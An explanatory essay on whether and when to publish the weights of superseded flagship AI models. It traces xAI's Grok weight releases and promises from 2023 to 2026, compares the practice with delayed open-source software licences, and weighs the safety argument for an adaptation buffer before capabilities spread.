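# Publishing the Weights of Superseded Flagship AI Models: xAI's Grok Releases and the Value of a Delay

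## What changes when a model's weights are published

A company that trains a large AI model can sell access to it or give the model itself away. Some companies first sell access to their flagship, the most capable general model they offer, while keeping it on their own computers, then let anyone download it once a newer model has replaced it. The best-known example is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the chatbot Grok. It published Grok-1 in March 2024 and Grok 2, which Musk calls Grok 2.5, in August 2025. Musk promised Grok 3 for about February 2026. People who download a model released this way get a set of very large files that hold its weights.

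### Weights, base models and post-trained models

Models like those behind Grok and ChatGPT are neural networks, made of many layers of simple processing units, with each layer passing numbers to the next. Every connection between two units has a weight, a number that sets the connection's strength. During training, a program feeds the network an example, measures how far its output is from the right one, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. It repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. The resulting weights contain what the model has learned, so anyone who has them can run the model with a fairly short program and enough hardware.

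Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe two main stages of training in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model, which continues text. Given a question, a base model may answer it or may add five more questions, since a page of questions is also plausible text. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data, and they reward answers that people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, answers that a checker can confirm. They also train the model to refuse harmful requests. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and a person who downloads the weights avoids most of that cost.

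xAI's *Open Release of Grok-1* describes the first of the two published Groks as a raw base model from a pre-training run that ended in October 2023, with no tuning for dialogue. The page for the later release, xAI's *Grok 2*, describes a post-trained model, which a user can talk to at once.

Both are mixture-of-experts models. An ordinary network uses all of its weights to produce each token, which is a word or part of a word. A mixture-of-experts model has several parallel blocks of weights, called experts, and a small routing component that picks a few of them for each token. Grok-1 uses two of its eight experts for each token, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI releases Grok-1* (2024), so about a quarter of its 314 billion weights are active at a time.

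This saves computation but not memory, because the next token may need different experts and all eight have to be ready. *xAI just released a 314B MoE model called Grok-1. So what?*, from the Vector Institute, a Canadian research institute, puts the requirement at eight data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Grok 2 is somewhat smaller, with 268 billion weights according to Beebom's *Elon Musk Open-Sources Grok 2.5; Pledges Grok 3 Release in Six Months*. At two bytes per weight, that is 536 gigabytes, close to the roughly 500 gigabytes xAI gives for the download. xAI's instructions call for compressing the weights to about one byte each and spreading them over eight GPUs with more than 40 gigabytes of memory each.

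Anyone can download such a model, but running it takes a server that a company or university department might own and a private person almost certainly does not. A single hosting firm with the right machines can offer the model to everyone else, so the hardware requirement limits access less than it seems to.

### Open weights and open source

These releases are open-weight models, a term for any model whose weights anyone can download, whatever the licence and whether or not the developer has published anything else. Musk and much of the press call them "open source", but they are not open source in the strict sense, which requires more than downloadable weights.

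The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has also written a definition of open-source AI. Under version 1.0, people must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. People need certain materials to exercise these freedoms, so the definition requires developers to provide the weights, the complete code used to train and run the system, and information about the training data detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". Developers need not release data they have no right to share, but they must describe it completely. A developer can call weights "open source weights" only if it also provides the data information and the code.

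A generous licence alone does not make a model fully open, as Grok-1 shows. xAI released it under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that permits commercial use and modification, but the announcement describes the training data only as "a large amount of text data". Grok 2 is less open. The European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2* entry records only the final weights, with no base model, training code or information about data. xAI also released it under its own licence, which the engineer Tim Kellogg called "custom with some anti-competitive terms" in Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5*.

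xAI is hardly alone in this. When Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, went through sixteen notable open releases for Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), it found none that came with the data recipe the definition asks for. Musk himself saw the difficulty early. Asked about delayed open source in November 2023, in an interview that appears in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, Musk wondered what the "source" of a model even was, since the thing is a giant file with "a bunch of numbers" and very little code. Most of the work, Musk added, goes into curating the data. If that is right, a release of weights alone leaves out the part that took the most work.

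Open weights are still useful, because someone who wants to run or adapt a model mainly needs the weights. The missing parts matter to someone who wants to know what went into the model or to build another like it. In Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, Stanford computer scientist James Landay cautions that organisations that adopt a model of unknown provenance "might not know what's in there".

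### Using a service and holding the weights

A person who uses a closed model sends text to computers that the developer or a partner runs, and gets text back. The model stays on those computers. The developer may let customers do a lot with it, including fine-tuning in some cases, but only through the service.

According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a developer who hosts a model can monitor its use, cap the number of requests, detect unusual activity, revoke a user's access, update the safeguards, investigate abuse, and shut the model down. Once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer can do none of this to that copy. Without the developer's agreement or knowledge, the new holder can fine-tune the model for another purpose, compress it to run more cheaply, combine it with other models, build it into an agent that acts through software tools, and share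 the result.

Some of the protections in a commercial AI product are outside the model's weights. ChatGPT, for instance, is a system built around models, and such a system can include filters that check what users type and what the model produces. Downloading the weights does not provide those filters. When OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published two open-weight models in August 2025, it warned in the *gpt-oss model card* that developers would in some contexts have to add their own safeguards to match the protections in its service. The weights do retain the refusals a model learned in post-training, but someone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

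The same facts mostly benefit anyone who holds a copy of the weights. Bengio and colleagues note that users can keep sensitive data from third parties by running a model on their own devices, and that developers can adapt one to a minority language, legal drafting or medical notes. Outside researchers can look inside the network and test it for flaws in ways that a hosted service does not allow. A firm with its own copy can also use it for as long as it likes, whereas a customer who has built a product on a hosted model must rebuild it when the developer retires that model.

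Publishing a model's weights also cannot be undone. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues regard that as a significant barrier to casual misuse. But anyone who already has a copy can keep it or post it somewhere else. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) puts downloads of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, at more than 3 million a month from Hugging Face. No recall could reach all of those copies. A developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone switch to it.

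Developers can regain a little visibility into how people use a model after its weights are published. They can try to watermark the text it generates or fingerprint its weights to trace altered versions. They can also monitor abuse of a similar model that they still host, which hints at what people may be doing with the downloaded one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes these methods and rates them as partial, because watermarks and fingerprints are harder to sustain once the weights are published, and indirect signals leave most use unseen.

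A developer that withholds a model's weights today can still publish them next year, but it cannot reverse the decision after publishing them.

### Release delay and catch-up lag

The *release delay* is the time from a model's launch as a product to the publication of its weights. It is easily confused with the *catch-up lag*, the time from a closed model's launch until some open-weight model reaches the same measured ability.

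Suppose a company launches a closed model, A, on 1 January 2030. On 1 June a competitor publishes the weights of a model that scores just as well on the usual tests. On 1 October the company launches A's successor, B, and on 1 January 2031 it publishes A's weights. The release delay is twelve months and the catch-up lag is five. By then, people have been able to download an equally capable model for seven months.

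If the competitor's model instead comes out on 1 June 2031, nobody matches A before its own weights are published, and publishing them makes that level of ability public five months earlier than the competitor would have. In general, if D is the release delay and L is the time other developers' open-weight models need to catch up, the ability stays out of open circulation for min(D, L), the shorter of the two. The company chooses D but has very little control over L. Once D is longer than L, adding another month to the delay keeps A's own weights private for a month longer but does nothing to keep that level of ability from the public.

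The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On that index, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average since January 2026. Two models with the same overall score can still differ a good deal on a particular task.

### Three rules for when to publish

A developer that plans to publish an old flagship's weights needs a rule for choosing the date. Public statements tend to conflate three such rules, which give different dates for model A.

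| Rule | What settles the date | When A's weights appear |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | A set number of months after launch, say twelve | 1 January 2031 |
| Successor | The launch of the next model, B | 1 October 2030 |
| Test | A safety test that A must pass | On any date, or never |

Musk stated two different rules for when to publish weights within about six months. In February 2025, The Independent reported him saying that xAI's general approach was to publish the last version of Grok once the next was fully out. He added that Grok 3 should first be "mature and stable", which would probably take a few months. That condition makes the rule harder for outsiders to check, because they can see when a model launches but must rely on xAI to say when it is mature. In August 2025, Musk set a time instead, promising to publish Grok 3 about six months from then. Grok 3 had been on the market since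 February 2025, so its weights would have come out about a year after its launch.

Anyone can check a fixed term, but it ignores whether the model has been superseded. With a term of six months, A's weights would have come out on 1 July 2030, while A was still the company's flagship. The successor rule keeps the flagship's weights unpublished, but the delay has no set length. It gets shorter when a developer releases new models faster, and it never ends if the next model never arrives. "One generation" may mean five months at one company and eighteen at another.

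Under a test rule, the decision to publish depends on what the model can do and what people could make it do once they have the weights, not on its age. OpenAI followed something like this rule in July 2025, with a model that it had meant from the start to publish. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, delayed the release for more safety tests without naming a new date, partly because once weights are out, "they can't be pulled back" (BGR, *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*). Aidan Clark, a research lead at the company, wrote that this model "can't be deprecated", meaning retired (The Decoder, *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*, 2025).

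Before the release in August, OpenAI fine-tuned a copy of gpt-oss-120b the way an attacker might and assessed it under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for severe risks. *Introducing gpt-oss* describes this test as an addition to the company's usual evaluations. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI reported that the altered versions stayed below its "high" capability thresholds. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a similar rule as general policy, under which most models would stay open to all, but only researchers with verified credentials could get the weights of a model that exceeds a defined safety threshold and still has clear scientific value.

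A developer can combine the rules, for example by publishing a model when its successor ships, provided that the old model passes a test. xAI's stated approach depends on the successor's release and the passage of time, which leaves open whether a delay of one generation restricts anything. Defenders call the delay a fair compromise because the developer earns money while the model is new and the public gets it afterwards. Critics who want more openness reply that the public gets too little, because the model is outdated and most of the materials behind it are missing. Others, who worry chiefly about misuse, object that age does not make weights safe, because a model can still do everything it could do at launch.

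## What xAI has published and promised since 2023

Musk suggested a delay as early as November 2023, the month in which xAI opened an early version of Grok to selected users. The podcaster Lex Fridman asked him about the pros and cons of open-sourcing AI as a way to keep one company from dominating the technology. Musk first said that a very capable model needs too much computing power to run on a home computer, at least for now. When Fridman narrowed the question to base models, Musk said he was generally in favour of open-sourcing them, "perhaps with a slight time delay, I don't know, six months even", according to the Lex Fridman Podcast transcript.

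Musk gave this opinion in conversation and did not say whether the six months would run from the end of training, a model's launch or the arrival of a newer model. He also gave no reason for waiting. He then turned to OpenAI, which he had helped found and fund, and said it had turned from an open-source non-profit into a closed company seeking maximum profit. He made the same complaint alongside several of his later statements about publishing Grok.

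### Grok-1

After the November preview, xAI rolled Grok out in December 2023 to subscribers to Premium+, the top tier of Musk's social network X. Early in 2024 Musk sued OpenAI, and OpenAI responded by releasing old emails in which he seemed to accept that it would not open-source everything. On 11 March 2024 Musk announced on X that xAI would open-source Grok. Verdict reported the announcement alongside his complaint that OpenAI had become a "closed-source, maximum-profit company".

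xAI kept this promise within a week. An archived copy of xAI's announcement carries the date 17 March 2024. The company distributed the model as a torrent, a file that downloaders pass on to one another, and Willison (2024), in *Grok-1 code and model weights release*, gives its size as 318 gigabytes. For 314 billion weights, that comes to about one byte each.

Grok-1 was still xAI's flagship when the company released its weights on 17 March. Eleven days later, xAI announced Grok-1.5, an improved version that early testers and existing users would get "in the coming days", as Malay Mail (2024) reported. These dates contradict TechBriefly's later description of the release as an instance of xAI's habit of opening older models once newer ones have stabilised. xAI probably knew that Grok-1.5 was nearly ready and that Grok-1 had only days left as the flagship, but it still published the weights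 before replacing the model, which is the reverse of the order Musk later described as the company's approach.

The Grok-1 release contains only the base model from October 2023. xAI did not publish the version X subscribers had been using, which had further training for conversation. Data Phoenix therefore concluded in *xAI is releasing the base model weights and network architecture* that the company had only "partly lived up to the promise". Anyone who wanted the subscribers' chatbot would have had to repeat the post-training without xAI's data.

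xAI released Grok-1's weights about four months after the November preview, three months after the wider rollout in December, and five months after pre-training ended. All three delays are shorter than the six months Musk had mentioned to Fridman.

xAI did not publish the weights of Grok-1.5, according to the reference site Curiosity. Under a policy of publishing each model's weights once its successor is out, they would have been due when Grok 2 launched in August 2024. Grok-1.5 would then have been the first Grok model whose weights xAI published after replacing it. Some accounts skip it and go directly from Grok-1 to Grok 2.

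### Grok 2, or Grok 2.5

The idea of publishing a model after its replacement arrives seems to date from the autumn of 2024. TechRadar's *Elon Musk says Grok 2 is going open source* recalls that Musk said he distrusted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and then contrasted himself with Altman by citing a plan to open each xAI model once the next was complete.

Musk gave the best-known version of the plan at the launch of Grok 3, which was livestreamed on Monday 17 February 2025, according to Axios' *Elon Musk unveils Grok 3 chatbot* (2025). (British reports give Tuesday.) He said xAI's general approach was to open-source the last version "when the next version is fully out", as quoted in The Independent's *Elon Musk unveils xAI’s Grok 3*. Grok 2 would be open-sourced when Grok 3 was "mature and stable", which he expected "within a few months".

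Grok 3 met neither condition that day. On X, only Premium+ subscribers could use it, and its voice mode was not yet available, so Musk had a fair reason not to publish Grok 2 immediately.

The few months turned into six. xAI released the Grok 2 weights on Saturday 23 August 2025, going by the Reuters report *Musk says xAI open sources Grok 2.5* (Dey, 2025). Grok 2 was by then two versions behind, because xAI had launched Grok 4 in July. Musk had described Grok 3 as "an order of magnitude more capable" than Grok 2. That is a sales claim, not a measurement, but by Musk's own account the released model was far weaker than one xAI had already replaced as its flagship.

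"Grok 2" and "Grok 2.5" refer to the same release. Musk's post on X, which The Daily Star's *Musk says xAI open sources Grok 2.5* (2025) reproduces, calls the model Grok 2.5 and says it "was our best model last year". The files carry the name Grok 2, as The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* points out. xAI's model card, the page that accompanies the files on Hugging Face, also uses the name Grok 2. It never mentions 2.5 and describes the model only as one that xAI trained and used in 2024.

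The release delay depends on which version of Grok 2 the files contain, and the model card does not make this clear. If they contain the model xAI launched in August 2024, the delay is twelve months. The number 2.5 and the phrase "our best model last year" might suggest a later revision, and for a version from December 2024 the delay would be about eight months. The text below uses twelve months because it is the better figure for Grok 2 as a product.

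Some coverage made the release look more current than it was. Alomar's *Grok 3 will be out in six months, says Elon Musk* described Grok 2.5 as xAI's current chatbot, though it also mentioned that Grok 4 had launched a month earlier. The Daily Star called Grok 3 the company's latest version. A reader of either could easily have concluded that xAI was giving away its current flagship and would soon give away the next.

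The download consists of 42 files. xAI's entry in a Hugging Face catalogue for Dell servers lists 269.5 billion weights, slightly more than the 268 billion in press reports. The release contains the assistant but not its base model, whereas xAI released only the base model of Grok-1. Outsiders therefore cannot compare the base model with the assistant in either generation to see what xAI's post-training changed.

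### Grok 3

In the post announcing Grok 2.5, Musk promised that Grok 3 would follow "in about 6 months". Counting from 23 August 2025, that means late February 2026. The Daily Star and *Elon Musk’s xAI joins open-source AI race against China* (Jiang) both said Grok 3 would become open source *within* six months, which turns his estimate into a deadline.

Though only an estimate, this was the most definite statement Musk had made about publishing a superseded model, because he named the model and gave a number of months. The timetable was also slower than his general approach required. Grok 4 was already on sale in August 2025, so if xAI had strictly followed "when the next version is fully out", it would have published Grok 3 at about the same time as Grok 2.

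On 8 February 2026, about two weeks before the promise fell due, Musk renewed it by answering "Yes" when someone on X asked whether xAI would make Grok 3 openly available. He had repeated the pledge but published nothing, so TechBriefly was too generous in writing that the confirmation "fulfills a pledge". He also gave no date, so he could have meant that the weights would arrive on schedule or only that xAI still intended to publish them at some point.

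Less than a week before, Musk had announced that SpaceX, his rocket company, had acquired xAI in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion. Musk, who had made the promise, remained in charge and could still keep it.

xAI had not released the weights by the end of February. On 30 April 2026, Musk was asked about open-sourcing Grok under oath, in his lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Musk argued that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission to become a for-profit business, and OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, cross-examined him about how he ran his own AI company. According to *Law*, The Verge's running report from the courtroom (Lopatto and Robertson, 2026), Savitt first brought up an old email saying it would make sense for OpenAI to become less open as AI advanced, to which Musk had replied "yup". He then asked whether xAI had made its own advanced versions of Grok open source. "No,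 but it will," Musk answered.

Piedmont Exedra, reporting on the same day in court, also recorded Musk's concession that xAI had not open-sourced its most current models. The concession is unremarkable, because a company that publishes old models after a delay will always have current ones it has not published, and Musk had never promised otherwise. The second half of his answer, "It will," covers the advanced versions of Grok in general, which makes it a wider promise than the one about Grok 3. He named no model or date, though, whereas in August 2025, eight months earlier, he had given both a model and a month.

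Savitt was questioning Musk's consistency and did not need a definite answer about Grok 3. In closing arguments, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy returned to the theme. She argued that if Musk had really believed artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, had to be developed by a non-profit, open-source company, he would have set up his own AI company that way. Instead, he launched it as a for-profit business. The jury sided with OpenAI, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported, but its verdict did not decide anything about Grok.

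By the summer, users were complaining. Daily News' *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3* summarises a Reddit discussion in which people noted that the promised six months had long since passed and that Grok 3 was still available only through xAI's own products. A summary of a forum thread is usually weak evidence, but people who want to download a model tend to notice when it is released. In November 2026, Musk received another public appeal to release Grok 3, which suggests that the weights were still unpublished. There was no sign of them by early December, more than nine months after the promised date.

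### Releases of code in 2026

xAI did publish things in 2026, and Musk attached the words "open source" to more of them. None was a set of Grok weights.

In late January the company published the recommendation algorithm for X on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The algorithm uses Grok to decide which posts appear in a user's feed. Outsiders can study how X ranks posts, but the release does not include the Grok model behind xAI's chatbot.

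The larger release came on 15 July, when xAI published the entire code of its coding tool, Grok Build, under Apache 2.0, the licence it had used for Grok-1. Grok Build runs on a programmer's own computer, reads the files in a project and sends material to a Grok model. The release followed users' discovery that starting the tool in a folder could upload the whole folder to xAI's cloud storage. One user who had started it in a home directory reported watching it upload passwords, private keys, documents and photographs. xAI also disabled the upload feature, and Musk promised to delete all the data it had collected.

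Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, counted 844,530 lines of code and presumed that xAI was trying to win back its users' trust. The release suited that purpose because anyone can now read the instructions that the tool gives to the model and check what became of the upload feature. Willison found remnants of that feature in the code, apparently switched off.

The tool needs a model to work, however. xAI announced that users could run Grok Build entirely on their own machines with their own "inference", which means supplying a model themselves. Users who wanted a Grok model could choose between Grok-1 from 2023 and Grok 2 from 2024. xAI did not release the weights of the Grok model that the tool normally used.

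Mullick (2026) reported in *Elon Musk pledges to make X open source after Grok backlash* that Musk pledged on the same occasion to open the whole codebase of X, the software behind the social network. Someone who followed xAI only through headlines could therefore have seen the phrase "open source" in January, February and July of 2026 and assumed that Grok 3 was among the releases.

### How long the delays have been

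The table below lists the launches alongside the promises. A model's successor here means the next version xAI released under a new number, including half-steps such as Grok-1.5.

| Model | Launch | Successor's launch | Promised date for the weights | Weights published | Release delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | November 2023 (preview) | Grok-1.5, announced 28 March 2024 | March 2024 | 17 March 2024 (base model only) | About 4 months |
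| Grok-1.5 | Announced 28 March 2024 | Grok 2, August 2024 | None | Never | None to measure |
| Grok 2 ("Grok 2.5") | August 2024 | Grok 3, 17 February 2025 | "Within a few months" of February 2025 | 23 August 2025 | 12 months |
| Grok 3 | 17 February 2025 | Grok 4, July 2025 | About February 2026 | No sign by early December 2026 | More than 21 months so far |

So far, only the Grok 2 row shows xAI doing what it is known for, which is publishing the old flagship's weights after the new model arrives. Grok-1 had not been superseded when its weights came out, Grok-1.5 stayed closed, and Grok 3 is late. One case is too few to establish a normal delay, so it would be a mistake to treat twelve months as xAI's policy.

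xAI also waited longer than one generation to publish Grok 2. Grok 3 launched six months after Grok 2, and Grok 4 launched five months after Grok 3. On the strictest reading of a one-generation delay, xAI would have published each model on the day its successor launched, which means Grok 2 in February 2025 and Grok 3 in July 2025. Those delays would have been close to the six months that Musk suggested to Fridman. xAI took twice as long as that reading required with Grok 2, and has already taken more than four times as long with Grok 3. Arguments for or against "a delay of one generation" that rely on xAI's example are therefore about a policy that xAI has announced but not yet followed.

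The rule has also become harder to apply since Musk stated it. In February 2025 it was clear enough which versions were the last and the next. Grok 4.5 reached the public in July 2026, and Musk gave the date as Thursday the 9th, according to PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026). Grok-1.5 counted as a new version in 2024, but Musk has never said how the rule treats half-step releases, so it is unclear whether Grok 4.5 obliges xAI to publish Grok 4. He has given no date for publishing Grok 4.

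A bigger difficulty is that the February 2025 rule supports two very different timetables. On 28 June 2026, Musk announced that the company would release a new model every month for the rest of the year, each one "trained completely from scratch", according to TMTPost's Chinese-language report *马斯克：SpaceX计划今年每月发布一个全新的人工智能模型*. If each of these counts as the next version, following the rule to the letter would mean publishing the weights of month-old models by the autumn. If only a new whole number counts, the wait could be a year or longer, since Grok 4 appeared in July 2025 and xAI was still numbering its models in the fours a year later.

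## The case for publishing after a delay

Whether a delay is a good policy does not depend on whether xAI meets its deadlines. A developer that published every old flagship on time would still have to answer critics who want the weights published at launch and others who want them kept private. Defenders of a delay make three separate arguments: the developer can earn back its costs, society can prepare for what the model makes possible, and outsiders eventually get a system that one company would otherwise keep to itself.

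### Earning from a model while it is new

Training a flagship model is expensive, and the developer has only a short time to earn the money back before a better model appears. If it publishes the weights at launch, any hosting firm can sell the same model without having paid for the training. Most paying customers move on once a successor arrives, so the developer gives up little by publishing the old model's weights then, and the public gets weights it would not otherwise have had.

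Software companies have made similar bargains since the 1990s. Schoen, Vasile and Fogel (2024) surveyed them in *Delayed Open Source Publication*, written for the Open Source Initiative with funding from Sentry, which uses a delayed licence itself. They define the practice as distributing software under a proprietary licence and later, as planned, publishing its source code under an open-source one. Some developers set a fixed term, while others follow a successor rule like Musk's. They found successor rules in the early history of the practice but far fewer today.

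The best-known releases of this sort came from id Software, which made the games Doom and Quake. Its lead programmer, John Carmack, published the code of the studio's game engines (the programs that draw a game's world and run its rules) after newer engines had shipped.

| Engine | Game launched | Code published | Approximate wait | Newer id engine by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doom | 1993 | December 1997 | 4 years | Quake (1996) |
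| Quake | 1996 | December 1999 | 3½ years | Quake II (1997) |
| Quake II | 1997 | December 2001 | 4 years | Quake III (1999) |
| Quake III | 1999 | August 2005 | Nearly 6 years | Doom 3 (2004) |
| Doom 3 | 2004 | 2011 | 7 years | Rage (2011) |

id Software still had a product to sell after it released its code. In his note with the first release, id Software's *DOOM source code* (1997), Carmack permitted only non-profit use and reminded people that they still had to buy the game's data. He allowed a switch to the GNU General Public License (GPL), a standard open-source licence, in October 1999, according to DoomWiki's *Doom source code*. id had also earned money from its engines before giving them away. Other studios had licensed the Quake III engine for games including Medal of Honor and Call of Duty, as bit-tech noted when the code came out.

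Carmack's colleagues had feared that the releases would help competitors. In an interview that appears in Rock Paper Shotgun's *Free Doom 3 Source Code Available*, he said he did not think this had happened, because rival studios were good enough to build their own engines. Meanwhile, people had learned programming from the code, written doctoral theses on it and used it to get jobs in the industry. Carmack was not a neutral witness, since he called the releases his "pet thing", but he also recalled a sceptical partner coming round to them. ZeniMax Media bought the studio in 2009, Carmack left in 2013, and id's engines since Doom 3 have all remained proprietary.

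Schoen and colleagues do not treat id as a core example, because it usually made no public commitment to a schedule. xAI has made firmer promises than id but published far fewer superseded products.

The Business Source License writes the promise into its terms. The database company MariaDB wrote the licence in 2016 and revised it the next year. Under the current text, which SPDX's *Business Source License 1.1* reproduces, anyone may read, change and share the source code from the start and run it for purposes such as testing. Running it in a live business requires a paid licence, unless the developer has granted an exception. An open-source licence compatible with the GPL takes effect on a date the developer names or four years after a version's first public release, whichever comes first. Nobody has to upload or decide anything on that day, and each version has its own date.

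Most of the sixteen projects that Schoen and colleagues list chose a delay of three or four years. Sentry left the BSL in November 2023 for its own licence, whose restrictions last two years and mainly forbid services that compete with the developer's. MariaDB's *Adopting and Developing BSL Software* recommends four years for most products but suggests that a shorter delay may attract more outside contributors when the software changes quickly.

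The commercial argument holds only if customers value the newest version enough to pay for it. Schoen and colleagues see some evidence that a delay works best for fast-changing software of this kind. If a year-old version suits most customers, the delay no longer serves its purpose. The makers of Ghostscript, a program that prepares documents for printing, used to publish versions under the GPL about a year late. They dropped the delay in 2006 after concluding that it had little effect on whether companies paid for a licence.

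AI models seem to meet the condition easily, since a new flagship can make the last one look poor within months. But Schoen and colleagues suspect that the benefits of openness shrink as a delay grows, and a model becomes outdated much faster than a database. Publishing is easiest for the developer when the model has lost most of its value, which is also when the public has least to gain.

The software precedents are more generous than xAI's release of Grok 2. Under the Business Source License, people have the code throughout the delay and the commercial restrictions end when the delay does, whereas xAI withheld Grok 2's weights during the delay and kept some restrictions after it.

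A delay benefits the public only if the developer would otherwise have kept the model closed. In August 2023 the software company HashiCorp moved Terraform, a widely used tool for managing computer infrastructure, from an open-source licence to the Business Source License, under which each version becomes open source after four years. Critics complained of a bait-and-switch, and some launched a rival version, OpenTofu, from the last open-source code. xAI took a similar step back when it delayed publishing Grok 2, having published Grok-1 while it was still the flagship.

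### Finding faults and preparing defences

The safety argument for a delay is based on the fact that a developer cannot recall published weights. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that developers may miss some of a model's dangerous abilities, which then become apparent only once many people can use it. Serving the model before publishing its weights gives the developer a chance to learn about these abilities while it can still act.

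In June 2026 the US Commerce Department placed export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, over a reported jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's safeguards). It lifted them on 30 June, according to a review by Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute. Anthropic then tested the same jailbreak on less capable commercial models, implicitly questioning what the ban had achieved, so the restrictions may have been an overreaction. But officials were able to impose them and then reverse them, and could have done neither if people had already downloaded the weights.

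A delay makes publication safer only if the developer looks for dangers while the model is in service and is willing to keep the weights private if it finds one. Under a rule that depends only on a successor's launch, the developer would have to publish the weights even if it had found a danger. Ordinary users also don't test everything that matters, because most of them never try to retrain the model.

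The broader version of the argument is about time for everyone else, and Pilz and colleagues offer a simple model of where that time comes from. A developer spends an amount *i* on computing power for training. Hardware turns the money into computing operations, and algorithms turn the operations into performance, *p*:

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Here *f*ₕ is how much computation a dollar buys, and *f*ₐ is how much performance that computation yields. As both improve over time, a given level of performance gets cheaper, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, and a given budget buys better performance, which they call the performance effect.

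Suppose a dangerous ability appears once *p* passes some threshold. The biggest spenders cross it first, followed by companies with moderate budgets and eventually individuals, but by then the biggest spenders are far beyond it. Pilz and colleagues cite an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train to 93% accuracy in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

According to the cited figures, AI hardware's performance per dollar doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the computation needed for image recognition every nine months. Together, these rates would halve the cost of training a model to a fixed level of ability about every six and a half months. If a model cost $100 million to train at first, a group with $10 million could afford to train its equal after about 22 months. Language models may well follow a different timetable, and this calculation leaves out copying, theft and open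 releases by others.

Publishing the weights removes the wait, because the group no longer has to train anything. Pilz and colleagues therefore advise developers to be cautious about speeding up the spread of advanced models. Their model supports waiting, but they do not recommend general publication afterwards and would prefer that developers give weights only to responsible researchers.

In the 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the waiting period an adaptation buffer. She defines it as the gap between the most advanced models and those that have spread widely, during which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. She argues that governments cannot keep a given AI capability scarce forever. To explain why, she imagines a world in which a nuclear weapon needs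 less uranium each year, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land.

Toner sees two ways to lengthen a buffer. Developers and governments can delay the date when an ability becomes widely available, or researchers can forecast that date better so that preparation starts earlier. She calls the existing lag between private frontier models and their open equivalents "valuable", a position close to that of people who defend a delay, although she is not writing specifically about publishing old flagships.

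An advantage of a successor rule over a fixed term is that the developer already has a better model when it publishes the old one's weights. Defenders could use the better model to find software flaws before attackers find them with the old one. Toner thinks this can work to some extent in some cases. Pilz and colleagues warn that it may fail in biology, where even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker model.

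#### What has to happen during a buffer

A delay helps only if people use it to prepare. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) presents adaptation as a necessary complement to limits on what AI systems can do. Adaptation begins with testing a model for dangerous abilities and telling governments and likely targets about them, since nobody can prepare for an ability that only the developer knows about.

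Against cyberattacks, Toner suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the best models into defensive software and planning how to recover from a major attack. Against biological threats, she suggests measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring disease and stockpiling protective equipment. She offers these as a sketch and leaves the actual list to specialists.

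Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, describe the later steps for cybersecurity. Governments must decide which defenders need help first, with power, water, transport and communications near the top. Engineers must then turn a capable model into a tool that a water utility or hospital can run safely, and they often have to install it on site. Ee and Kraprayoon compare a buffer period in which this work isn't done to China's "zero Covid" policy, which kept the virus out for about two years but left many elderly people poorly protected when it ended.

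The buffer lasts for min(D, L), the shorter of the release delay D and the catch-up lag L. It gives defenders enough time only if the time they need to prepare, T, is no longer than this. With a twelve-month delay and the recent average lag of about four months, defenders get about four months. A flagship that was already behind its rivals at launch gives them even less time.

Four months may be plenty for some defensive work. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) suggests that defenders of important software may have needed only a few weeks' head start over attackers in using Anthropic's Mythos. Vaccines, resilient infrastructure and stockpiles take much longer. Even software repairs can be slow. Aspen Digital gives a median of 43 days for fully resolving flaws in the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities.

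Mythos is also the best test so far of whether anyone uses a buffer. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld the model from the public and started Project Glasswing, which gave access to organisations that could use the model to find and fix flaws. Just Security counts 40 organisations in addition to the eleven founding partners, which include Apple, Google and Microsoft. It also reports that at least one group got into Mythos without permission through one of Anthropic's vendors, so the head start was not fully secure. Anthropic was restricting a new model rather than preparing to publish an old one, but the defenders' task was the same.

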